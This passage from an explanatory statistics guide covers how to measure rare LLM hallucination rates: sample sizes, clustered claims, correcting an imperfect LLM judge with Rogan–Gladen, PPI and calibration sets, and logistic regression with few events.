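To know a 1% rate to within a fifth of its value, a researcher needs 3.84 × 0.99/(0.04 × 0.01), or about 9,500 independent claims. (The textbook formula is good enough for planning here, because such a sample would contain about 95 failures. If it contained exactly 95, the Wilson interval would be 0.82% to 1.22%.)

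When *p* is small, *r* is close to *z* divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, *np*. Relative precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. Estimating any low rate to within a fifth of its value takes a little under 100 failures, or about 860 claims at a rate of 10% and 96,000 at 0.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims.

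Comparing two models needs a similar calculation. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples. If the two samples are independent and each has *n* claims, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

SE = √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

The researcher can distinguish the models if the observed gap is more than 1.96 SE, because the interval for the difference then excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of this (a **power** of 80%), the true gap has to be a further 0.84 SE above that threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting the true gap equal to 2.80 SE gives

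*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 1% hallucination rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 claims per model. With 2,000 per model, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 45%.

Detecting smaller gaps between models requires far larger samples. The December 2025 hallucination rates for two OpenAI models were 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A test would need about 16,400 independent claims per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

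Giving both models the same questions can reduce the sample needed, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out. If each answer contains one claim and the better model fails only on questions that the worse one also gets wrong, the 4,700 drops to about 1,600. That is the best case for these two rates, and the reduction is smaller when the models fail on different questions.

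In the study of invented package names, Churilov compared every pair of the five models, using about 40,000 answers per model. Ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would carry a substantial risk of at least one false alarm, so he used a stricter threshold. Seven of the ten differences in the rate per package name remained clear under it. The other three were among the three models with the highest rates, which ranged from 4.77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2 in between. By the formula above, distinguishing 4.77% from 5.02% would take about 117,000 independent package names per model.

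### Claims that share an answer

Those calculations assume that the claims are independent, but the 2,000 claims in the running example come from only 400 answers. When errors cluster in the same answers, the sample contains less information than 2,000 independent claims would.

Let *m* be the number of claims per answer and ρ the correlation between any two claims in the same answer. Each claim has a variance of σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), and each ordered pair of different claims adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the number of hallucinated claims in an answer is therefore

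*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the claims were independent, it would be just *m*σ². The factor in square brackets is the **design effect**, and dividing the number of claims by it gives the effective sample size.

With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 2,000 claims give about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. At this correlation, if one claim in an answer is hallucinated, each of the others has about a 21% chance of being hallucinated too, instead of 1%. The Wilson interval widens from 0.65%–1.54% to about 0.56%–1.78%. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value now takes about 17,100 claims, and distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 8,400 per model.

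Checking more claims in the same answers soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.2, an answer with 50 claims provides about as much information as 4.6 independent claims, and no answer, however long, can provide more than five independent claims would. A researcher who can check 50 more claims will therefore usually learn more by taking them from new answers.

The correlation itself is usually unknown, but the data can provide an estimate of its effect. Bowyer and colleagues describe a clustered standard error, which adds a term for claims that share an answer:

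SE² = *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + (1/*n*²) · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *p̂*)(*y*ⱼ − *p̂*)

Here *y* is 1 for a hallucinated claim and 0 for a sound one, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different claims within the same answer. Suppose the 20 hallucinated claims are in eight answers, four with two each and four with three each. The sum is then 31.2, and the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.36 percentage points. The 2,000 claims give only as much precision as about 780 independent claims would.

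The clustered formula still relies on a bell curve, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations its intervals were too narrow for small samples. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own success rate. The simulated data came from the same kind of model, which gave this method an advantage, but it also performed well when they changed the range of true scores.

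When a sample contains no failures, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, as the simple one does, and the sample offers no evidence about how failures cluster. A cautious researcher can count answers instead of claims. If 300 sound claims come from 60 answers with five claims each, the upper bound on the response-level rate is about 5%. When all answers have the same number of claims, the claim-level rate can't exceed the response-level rate, so the 5% bound applies to both, however strongly the claims are correlated. The 1% bound from counting 300 claims depends on the claims being independent.

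## How do a judge's errors distort a small rate?

A judge that is right about 98% of claims can report a hallucination rate nearly three times the true rate. Suppose the judge in the running example has a **sensitivity** of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of hallucinated claims, and a **specificity** of 98%, meaning it leaves 98% of sound claims unflagged. It catches 18 of the 20 hallucinated claims but also wrongly flags about 40 of the 1,980 sound ones, so it reports about 58 hallucinations instead of 20.

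| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 40 | 1,940 | 1,980 |
| Total | 58 | 1,942 | 2,000 |

The measured rate is 58 in 2,000, or 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%. Only 31% of the flags are right.

### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

Let *p* be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge's flags come from hallucinated claims that it catches and sound claims that it wrongly flags, so on average

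measured rate = Se · *p* + (1 − Sp) · (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 1%, a one-point change in sensitivity moves the measured rate by 0.01 points, while a one-point change in specificity moves it by 0.99 points, 99 times as much. A judge that missed every hallucination and wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims would report 1.98%, which is closer to the true 1% than the 2.9% from the better judge.

The same judge gives a nearly correct rate when hallucinations are common. If 30% of claims were hallucinated, it would flag 28.4%, because the hallucinations it missed would roughly cancel the sound claims it wrongly flagged. The two kinds of mistake cancel exactly when the true rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), or about 17% for this judge. The judge overestimates rates below that point and underestimates rates above it. A judge can therefore give nearly the right rate on a deliberately hard test and a badly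 wrong one on ordinary answers.

False flags also make relative improvements look smaller. If a developer halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall by only about a sixth, from 2.9% to 2.4%.

A low measured rate limits how often the grader can have flagged sound claims. OpenAI's grader found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on everyday prompts. Even if all those flags were wrong, the grader wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of sound claims, so its specificity on that sample was at least 99.2%. But the flags could be almost all false or almost all real errors. If the grader's sensitivity was 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9%.

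### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the equation for the measured rate can be solved for *p*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

measured rate = *p* · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and so

*p* = (measured rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. In the running example, the measured rate before rounding is 2.88%, and the correction gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88, which is 1%.

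Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors works only if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right. If the true rate is 1% and the researcher assumes a specificity of 99% when it is actually 98%, the estimate is 0.0188/0.89, or 2.1%, about twice the true rate. Assuming 97% gives −0.1%, which is impossible. Mistakes about sensitivity change the estimate much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 1.1%.

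The researcher has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a **calibration set**, a collection of claims that people have labelled and the judge has also marked. If the set has 200 sound claims and the judge wrongly flags 4 of them, its estimated specificity is 98%. The margin of error is about two points either way, which is twice the rate the researcher is trying to measure. The Wilson interval runs from 95.0% to 99.2%, which corresponds to corrected rates from below zero to about 2.4%.

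Shrinking this source of error to a fifth of the true rate would take about 24,300 labeled sound claims. Checking about 9,500 claims by hand, without a judge, would give the same precision with less labeling.

### Intervals and calibration

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty from calibration. Let *r* be the measured rate, *n* the number of judged claims, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the numbers of sound and hallucinated claims in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

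[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/*n*₀ + *p*² · Se(1 − Se)/*n*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here, and vice versa. At a 1% rate, (1 − *p*)² is 0.98 and *p*² is 0.0001, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters.

Their interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, as Agresti and Coull's does. Suppose the judge flags 58 of 2,000 claims, and in the calibration set it wrongly flags 4 of 200 sound claims and catches 45 of 50 hallucinated ones. The 95% interval for the hallucination rate then runs from 0% to 3.1%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the estimate's variance.

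A researcher who can choose the claims in the calibration set should therefore include mostly sound ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels, which in this example gives about 15 sound claims for each hallucinated one. The rule uses the measured rate because the true rate is unknown, and here the measured rate is nearly three times the true rate. Minimising the variance formula with the true rate gives a ratio of about 46 to 1.

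They also work out when a corrected judge estimates the rate more precisely than the same number of human labels used directly. By their condition, at a 1% rate and 90% sensitivity, the judge needs a specificity above about 99.3%, even with unlimited judged claims. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

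The interval performed well in simulations, with coverage close to 95% throughout. The simulated judge had error rates of 10% and 30%. The true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, so the simulations included models that were wrong 0% and 5% of the time, but none in between.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. **Prediction-powered inference** (PPI) avoids this by measuring how far the judge's overall rate is from the human one. People check a random sample of claims, the judge marks the same sample, and the researcher subtracts the judge's excess from its rate on a much larger set:

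estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

If people find hallucinations in 20 of 2,000 sampled claims (1%) and the judge flags 58 (2.9%), the judge overstates the rate by 1.9 percentage points. If the judge then flags 2.9% of a larger set, subtracting that excess gives an estimate of 1%.

The trouble is that false flags add noise to both of the judge's rates. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

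estimate = human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with an imperfect judge and large random samples, PPI gives a more precise estimate than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ at its best weight is more precise still. The table applies their variance formulas to the judge in the running example, assuming that people have checked 2,000 random claims and the judge has marked another 20,000.

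| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points either way |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 |
| PPI | 0.67 |
| Human labels only | 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.38 |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does better by giving the judge's verdicts a weight of about 0.28, but the 20,000 verdicts add only as much information as 660 more human labels. Most of the judge's flags are false, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the number of hallucinations. If the judge's specificity were 99.9%, the margin for PPI++ would fall to about 0.22 points.

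Chen and colleagues tested the methods on much more common outcomes. Their simulations used true rates from 10% to 90% and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. On real data, they estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, where the true shares ranged from 45% to 52%. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals that wide would be useless for measuring a 1% rate, but each data set had fewer than 500 comparisons, only a tenth of which people had labelled.

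Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI if the calibration set contains a higher proportion of failures than ordinary output does. In the set of 200 sound and 50 hallucinated claims, the judge flags 4 of the sound claims and 45 of the hallucinated ones. Its rate is therefore 49 in 250, slightly below the human rate of 50 in 250. PPI would therefore raise the measured rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, whereas Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%. Lee and colleagues confirm this pattern in a simulation where the calibration set and the test set had different accuracies.

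The advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both sets. If the extra failures are planted errors that are easier to spot than natural ones, the calibration set will overstate the judge's sensitivity. It will overstate the judge's specificity if its sound claims are unusually easy to recognise as sound, and at a 1% rate that matters much more.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

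With few human labels, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to prevent this with a constrained likelihood estimator. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 − Sp) that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, using only values of sensitivity and false-positive rate that are reasonably consistent with the human labels. By default, these are the values inside a 75% Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

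For example, if the judge has wrongly flagged 4 of 200 sound claims, the estimator restricts the false-positive rate to between about 1.3% and 3.7%. This prevents it from attributing nearly all of the judge's flags to real hallucinations, as it could if the false-positive rate could be zero. However, it introduces some bias when the true false-positive rate is outside that range.

Shen and colleagues tested the estimator on the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and on how often a model produced unsafe text. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, was up to about 9% lower than that of the best competing methods that treat all claims alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions in squared error correspond to typical errors up to about 5% and 16% smaller, a useful but modest gain.

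Their main simulations used failure rates of 40% to 60%, but their theory also covers rare failures. They show that an error in the limit on the false-positive rate biases the estimate (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as an equal error in the limit on sensitivity. At a 1% failure rate, that is 99 times as much, the same ratio as in the equation for the measured rate. They also warn that a human-labelled sample with very few failures may contain too little information to fit the model reliably.

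### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit and calculates how many outputs the judge would then flag. The model passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. The required margin depends on how many claims the judge has checked and how well the researcher knows the judge's error rates.

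Suppose the limit on the true hallucination rate is 2%. The judge would flag 2% + 0.88 × 2%, or about 3.8%, of the claims from a model exactly at the limit. With 2,000 judged claims, the same calibration set of 200 sound and 50 hallucinated claims, and an accepted 5% risk of passing a bad model, uncertainty lowers the passing mark to 2.0% of claims flagged. The model in the running example fails because the judge flags 2.9% of its claims, although its true rate is half the limit. Even a model that never hallucinated would pass only about half the time, because the judge would wrongly flag about 2% of its claims.

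Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the risk of passing a bad model to exceed 5%, although they describe their control over that risk as a finite-sample guarantee. The allowed excess shrinks as the calibration set grows and depends partly on the number of failures in the set. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about two hallucinations, so the guarantee would be weak. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

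Their main simulation tested models against a limit of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. The test kept the risk under control in the simulation and on three real data sets covering toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. With a good judge, it was more likely to pass a model that should pass than a test using human labels alone was. PPI usually did even better. The researchers prefer their own test because it shows how good the judge is and can help with choosing between judges.

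The 2% example falls far short of their condition for the judge to improve on human labels. The four papers offer little experimental support for using these corrections at a 1% rate. The simulations that Lee, Chen, Shen and their colleagues present as their main evidence don't include that rate, and a 25% limit is a very different problem.

### Checking flagged and unflagged claims by hand

A judge is much more useful for finding claims that people should check. In the running example, a person who checked all 58 flagged claims and made no mistakes would confirm the 18 real hallucinations and discard the other 40, giving a confirmed rate of 0.9%.

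But checking flagged claims can't find the hallucinations that the judge missed, so someone also has to check claims that the judge passed. Suppose a researcher picks 200 of the 1,942 unflagged claims at random and finds no hallucinations. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the unflagged claims could still be hallucinated, which is about 29 claims. Adding the 18 confirmed hallucinations gives 47 in 2,000, so the true share in this sample could be as high as about 2.4%.

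Only two hallucinations remain among the unflagged claims, and a random check of 200 would find neither about 80% of the time. If it found one, that one would count as nearly ten in the full set, and the estimated rate would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%. Ruling out even a few missed hallucinations takes a lot of checking. If four remained, checking half of the unflagged claims would still find none of them about one time in 16.

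This approach makes far better use of the judge than a correction based on random human labels. People check 258 claims, made up of the 58 flagged ones and 200 unflagged ones. Over repeated samples, the estimate would be about as precise as one from checking 1,060 randomly chosen claims by hand. Most of the real hallucinations are among the flagged claims, so checking every flagged claim finds most of them, instead of relying on a random sample to include a few.

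The estimate has to weight each checked claim by the number of claims it represents. Each flagged claim counts once because the researcher checked all of them, while each checked unflagged claim counts 9.7 times because the researcher checked only 200 of the 1,942. Dividing the 18 hallucinations by the 258 claims checked would ignore these weights and give 7%.

If the judge also gives a confidence score, the researcher can check more of the unflagged claims that have low scores. Shen and colleagues similarly assign more human labels to the groups where the judge seems less certain. This should find more of the false claims the judge missed, but only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The judge may pass a false claim with high confidence because it matches a mistake on a website, so the researcher still needs to sample some of the high-confidence claims.

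### Sharing a calibration set between models

A researcher comparing several models can safely reuse one estimate of the judge's error rates only if those rates are the same on every model's output. Researchers might want to reuse an estimate because human labels are expensive.

Suppose models A and B both hallucinate in 1% of claims. The judge's specificity is 98% for A but 97% for B, perhaps because B includes more obscure details that are hard to find in a search. The judge flags 2.9% of A's claims and 3.9% of B's. If the researcher uses A's calibration set for both, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 1% for A and 2.1% for B. B then appears to hallucinate about twice as often as A, and judging more claims would make this false difference look more certain.

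Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that shared calibration can reverse a comparison. He used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
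|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared calibration gave estimates further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

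Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model before sharing a calibration set across models. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish right from wrong answers. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. With Mistral Large as the judge in biology, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so sharing a calibration set was clearly risky.

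However, sharing a calibration between models can mislead even when their *J* is similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and Fiedler found no clear difference in *J*, but shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Both intervals again excluded zero.

His experiments concern accuracy on exam questions, where wrong answers are common. For rare hallucinations, *J* is probably a poor warning sign because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In the example with models A and B, *J* is nearly the same (0.88 and 0.87), but the corrected rates differ by a factor of two. Comparing specificity directly would be better. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 98% and 97% specificity would require about 3,800 sound claims from each model.

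Checking every flag by hand avoids the problem with specificity. The judge would flag about 58 of 2,000 claims from A and 77 from B, and people would confirm 18 hallucinations in each set. A difference in sensitivity could still distort the comparison, so the researcher would also need to check a sample of unflagged claims from both models.

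## How rare must a failure be before regression becomes unreliable?

A researcher who finds 20 hallucinated claims among 2,000 will want to know what they have in common. Hallucinations may be more frequent when the topic is obscure, the answer is long, or the claim has no citation. Researchers usually study such questions with regression, which estimates how the chance of an outcome changes with several features at once.

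The reliability of regression depends much more on the number of hallucinated claims in the data than on their percentage, so there is no particular hallucination rate at which it stops working. Regression can work at a rate of 0.1% if the data contain several hundred hallucinated claims, but not at 10% if they contain only five. With 20, a researcher can roughly estimate how one feature relates to hallucination, but not how eight do.

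### Logistic regression with 20 hallucinated claims

**Logistic regression** is the standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the probability that a claim is hallucinated, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ describe its topic, the length of its answer and whether it lacks a citation, the model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The intercept α is the log odds when every feature is zero. Each coefficient β is the change in the log odds when its feature goes up by one and the others stay the same. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an **odds ratio**. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the failure rates, so an odds ratio of 2 means that increasing the feature by one roughly doubles the hallucination rate. Software normally finds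 the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

Suppose that 1,000 of the claims are about obscure topics and 1,000 about familiar ones, and that 13 of the hallucinated claims are in the obscure group and 7 in the familiar group. The odds ratio is (13/987)/(7/993), or 1.87, and its logarithm is 0.63. The standard error of that logarithm is

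√(1/13 + 1/987 + 1/7 + 1/993) ≈ 0.47

so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.74 to 4.70. Obscure topics might multiply the odds of a hallucination nearly fivefold, or they might reduce them by a quarter.

The interval hardly changes if the same 20 hallucinated claims come from a much smaller or larger sample:

| Claims per group | Hallucinated (obscure, familiar) | Overall rate | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
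|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13, 7 | 10% | 1.99 | 0.76 to 5.21 |
| 1,000 | 13, 7 | 1% | 1.87 | 0.74 to 4.70 |
| 10,000 | 13, 7 | 0.1% | 1.86 | 0.74 to 4.66 |
| 10,000 | 130, 70 | 1% | 1.87 | 1.40 to 2.50 |

Finding 180 more hallucinated claims makes the effect clear, whereas checking 18,000 more sound ones barely reduces the standard error. The two terms for sound claims (1/987 and 1/993) make up less than 1% of the total under the square root in the standard error formula.

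### Wang's result

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version of this. Statisticians call each occurrence of the outcome an **event**, which here means one hallucinated claim. Let *n*₁ be the number of events, θ the true values of the intercept and coefficients, and θ̂ the estimates. As the data grow,

√*n*₁ · (θ̂ − θ)

settles into a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The estimation error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not with the square root of the full sample size.

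The proof assumes that events become an ever smaller share of the data while their number keeps growing, and that each feature's effect on the odds stays the same. Wang gives the example of phone calls while driving, which may make an accident more likely even though it remains unlikely. The theorem describes what happens as the number of events grows without limit, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether 20 events are enough.

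Wang also proves that discarding most of the non-events loses no precision in large samples, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the events. In the example, keeping all 20 hallucinated claims and a random 200 of the 1,980 sound ones would widen the interval by only 4% on the log scale, while keeping just 20 sound claims would widen it by 38%. Discarding sound claims can save a lot of work if someone has to record each claim's features by hand, but the analysis then has to correct for the artificially high share of failures.

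Copying the events adds no information, and Wang finds that it can make the estimates less precise. If the data set contained ten copies of each hallucinated claim and the software wrongly treated them as separate observations, the interval would shrink to 1.38 to 2.53, and obscure topics would appear to have a clear effect.

### Biased coefficients and probabilities

With few hallucinations, logistic regression also tends to exaggerate the effects of features. Suppose samples contain an average of 13 hallucinated claims about obscure topics and 7 about familiar ones. If a sample has only 4 in the familiar group, the logarithm of that count falls by 0.56, but if it has 10, the logarithm rises by only 0.36. Chance variation therefore lowers the average log odds, and it lowers them more in the group with fewer hallucinations, which widens the gap between the groups. The average log odds ratio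 would be about 0.66 when the true value is 0.63.

An error of 0.04 is much smaller than a standard error of 0.47, but the error can be larger when the model has more features or the effects are stronger. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each. In the scenarios with two features and 12 to 20 events, the regression exaggerated the coefficient by 8.4% on average and 31.2% in the worst case. With 40 to 60 events, the average fell to 2.9%. Adding non-events while keeping the number of events fixed also reduced the bias. None of these scenarios had an event rate below 10%, so the exact percentages may not apply to a rate of 1%.

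Gary King and Langche Zeng warned in 2001 that logistic regression can also underestimate the probability of a rare event. Part of the reason is that a single best estimate of the coefficients ignores uncertainty about them. Suppose that, given the data, two values are equally plausible for the log odds of some kind of claim, −5.6 and −3.6. The corresponding probabilities are 0.37% and 2.66%, which average 1.5%. A regression that uses the midpoint of the log odds, −4.6, predicts only 1.0%.

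If the model has an intercept, maximum likelihood still makes the fitted probabilities average to the observed rate over the whole sample. A researcher who compares only the averages won't notice that the probabilities for particular kinds of claim are too low or too high.

### When the regression has no finite answer

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 claims lack a citation and none of those 100 is hallucinated. If the true rate is 1% with or without a citation, this will happen 37% of the time. The observed odds of a hallucination among those 100 claims are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Lowering the coefficient for a missing citation always improves the fit slightly, so it has no finite best estimate.

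This is a form of **separation**, in which the features divide events from non-events perfectly. In the example, the division is perfect only for claims without a citation, so statisticians call it quasi-complete separation. In complete separation, the features, alone or in combination, put every event on one side of a line and every non-event on the other. Separation becomes more likely with each added feature because the regression has another direction in which to draw the line.

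The software may still print a misleading coefficient. It searches for the best value in steps and may stop at, say, −15 with an enormous standard error, and different software may stop somewhere else. A coefficient of −15 would mean that leaving out a citation almost guarantees a true claim, which the data don't establish. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 claims is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Missing citations could nearly triple the odds of a hallucination and still produce these data.

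van Smeden and colleagues show how arbitrary the output can be. They simulated data sets with four events, four non-events and one feature, whose true coefficient was 1.39. Depending on how they detected and removed separated data sets, and on when the software stopped searching, the average error in the coefficient ranged from 0.19 to 41.3. Discarding the separated data sets doesn't solve the problem, since they tend to be the ones in which the feature and the outcome are most strongly associated. Penalised methods, which the next section covers, keep the estimates finite.

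### Why significant effects are usually too large

Even an unbiased method will produce exaggerated findings if researchers report only the significant ones. With a standard error of 0.47, an estimated odds ratio above 1 must be at least about 2.52 for its 95% interval to exclude 1. If the true ratio is 1.87, only about 26% of studies of this size will produce an estimate that high. All of those estimates will overstate the effect, and half of them will be above about 3.2.

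Significant results exaggerate small effects more than large ones. If obscure topics multiply the odds of hallucination by 1.3, an estimate in that direction has to be nearly twice as large as the true effect to reach significance. A researcher who tests many features and reports only the significant ones is likely to end up with a list of large effects, some of which are due to chance. Testing eight features unrelated to hallucination at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 34% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent.

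A researcher would need about 90 hallucinated claims to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.87. That means checking about 9,000 claims if 1% are hallucinated, or 90,000 if 0.1% are.

### Claims that share an answer

The 20 hallucinated claims may also represent fewer than 20 separate failures. In the earlier example of clustering, they came from only eight answers. Suppose five of those answers contain the 13 hallucinated claims about obscure topics, and the other three contain the 7 about familiar ones. All the claims in an answer share its topic, so the comparison between obscure and familiar topics is between five bad answers and three.

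If each group has 200 answers, the odds ratio for an answer containing at least one hallucination is 1.68, with an interval from about 0.40 to 7.14. A regression that treats the claims as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 0.74 to 4.70. Its intervals would also be too narrow for answer length and any other variable that is the same for every claim in an answer.

Clustering does less harm when the feature varies within an answer. For example, if some claims in an answer have citations and others don't, a researcher can compare claims that share a topic, a user and any mistake about who the answer describes.

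### What the judge's mistakes do to an odds ratio

So far the researcher has known which claims are hallucinated. Now suppose that the labels come from the judge in the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity for both groups. On average, the judge's flags would look like this:

| | Obscure topics | Familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims flagged | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Sound claims flagged | 19.7 | 19.9 |
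| All flags | 31.4 | 26.2 |

The odds ratio calculated from the flags is about 1.21, much closer to 1 than the 1.87 from correct labels. About two-thirds of the flags are false, and these false flags are split almost evenly between the groups, so they hide most of the difference in real hallucinations.

The interval runs from about 0.71 to 2.05. It is narrower than the interval from correct labels because the regression treats all 58 flags as events, but it estimates the wrong quantity. With 4,000 claims in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.83 to 1.75 and exclude the ratio that correct labels give.

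The judge can also make two groups look different when their hallucination rates are the same. Suppose both groups contain 10 hallucinated claims, but specificity is 97% for obscure topics and 98% for familiar ones, perhaps because evidence about obscure topics is harder to find. The judge would flag about 39 claims in the obscure group and 29 in the familiar group, for an odds ratio of 1.36. A regression on the judge's labels can't distinguish features that make a model hallucinate from features that make a sound claim hard to verify. Topic, length and missing citations could plausibly do either, so someone should check the flagged claims by hand before looking for causes.

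### The rule of ten events per variable

Researchers often decide how many features a regression can handle by counting **events per variable** (EPV), the number of events divided by the number of coefficients, excluding the intercept. Events are whichever outcome is less common, failures or successes. The traditional minimum is ten, so 20 hallucinated claims allow two coefficients. Eight features with one coefficient each, such as length and missing citation, would give an EPV of 2.5. A feature with more than two categories needs more than one coefficient. For example, a topic feature that can be medicine, law or history needs two.

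The rule is popular in medicine, where much of the evidence for it comes from one set of simulations. Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996), in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable*, started with a heart trial of 673 patients, 252 of whom died, and seven predictors of death. They generated 500 samples at each of six values of events per variable (EPV), from 2 to 25, and found no major problem above 10. But 37% of the patients in the original trial had died, so the study tested the effect of having few events without testing a very low event rate.

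Later simulations disagreed about whether the rule of ten events per variable (EPV) is too strict or too lenient. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, found acceptable bias and coverage below ten in a range of situations and argued that researchers could relax the rule. Severe problems occurred mainly at an EPV of 2 to 4, a range that includes the eight-feature model, at 2.5. Courvoisier, Combescure and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of logistic regression modeling*, found substantial problems in many situations even above ten.

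Van Smeden and colleagues attribute the disagreement to at least two causes. The studies simulated different effect sizes, sample sizes and numbers of features, all of which affect the bias at a given EPV. They also differed in how they handled separated data sets, which are most common when the EPV is low. Van Smeden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the rule of ten is weak. In their own simulations, bias at a fixed EPV fell as they added features, presumably because the total number of events rose too. An EPV of 10 means 10 events for a model with one feature and 40 for a model with four, so there is no good reason to expect the two models to behave alike.

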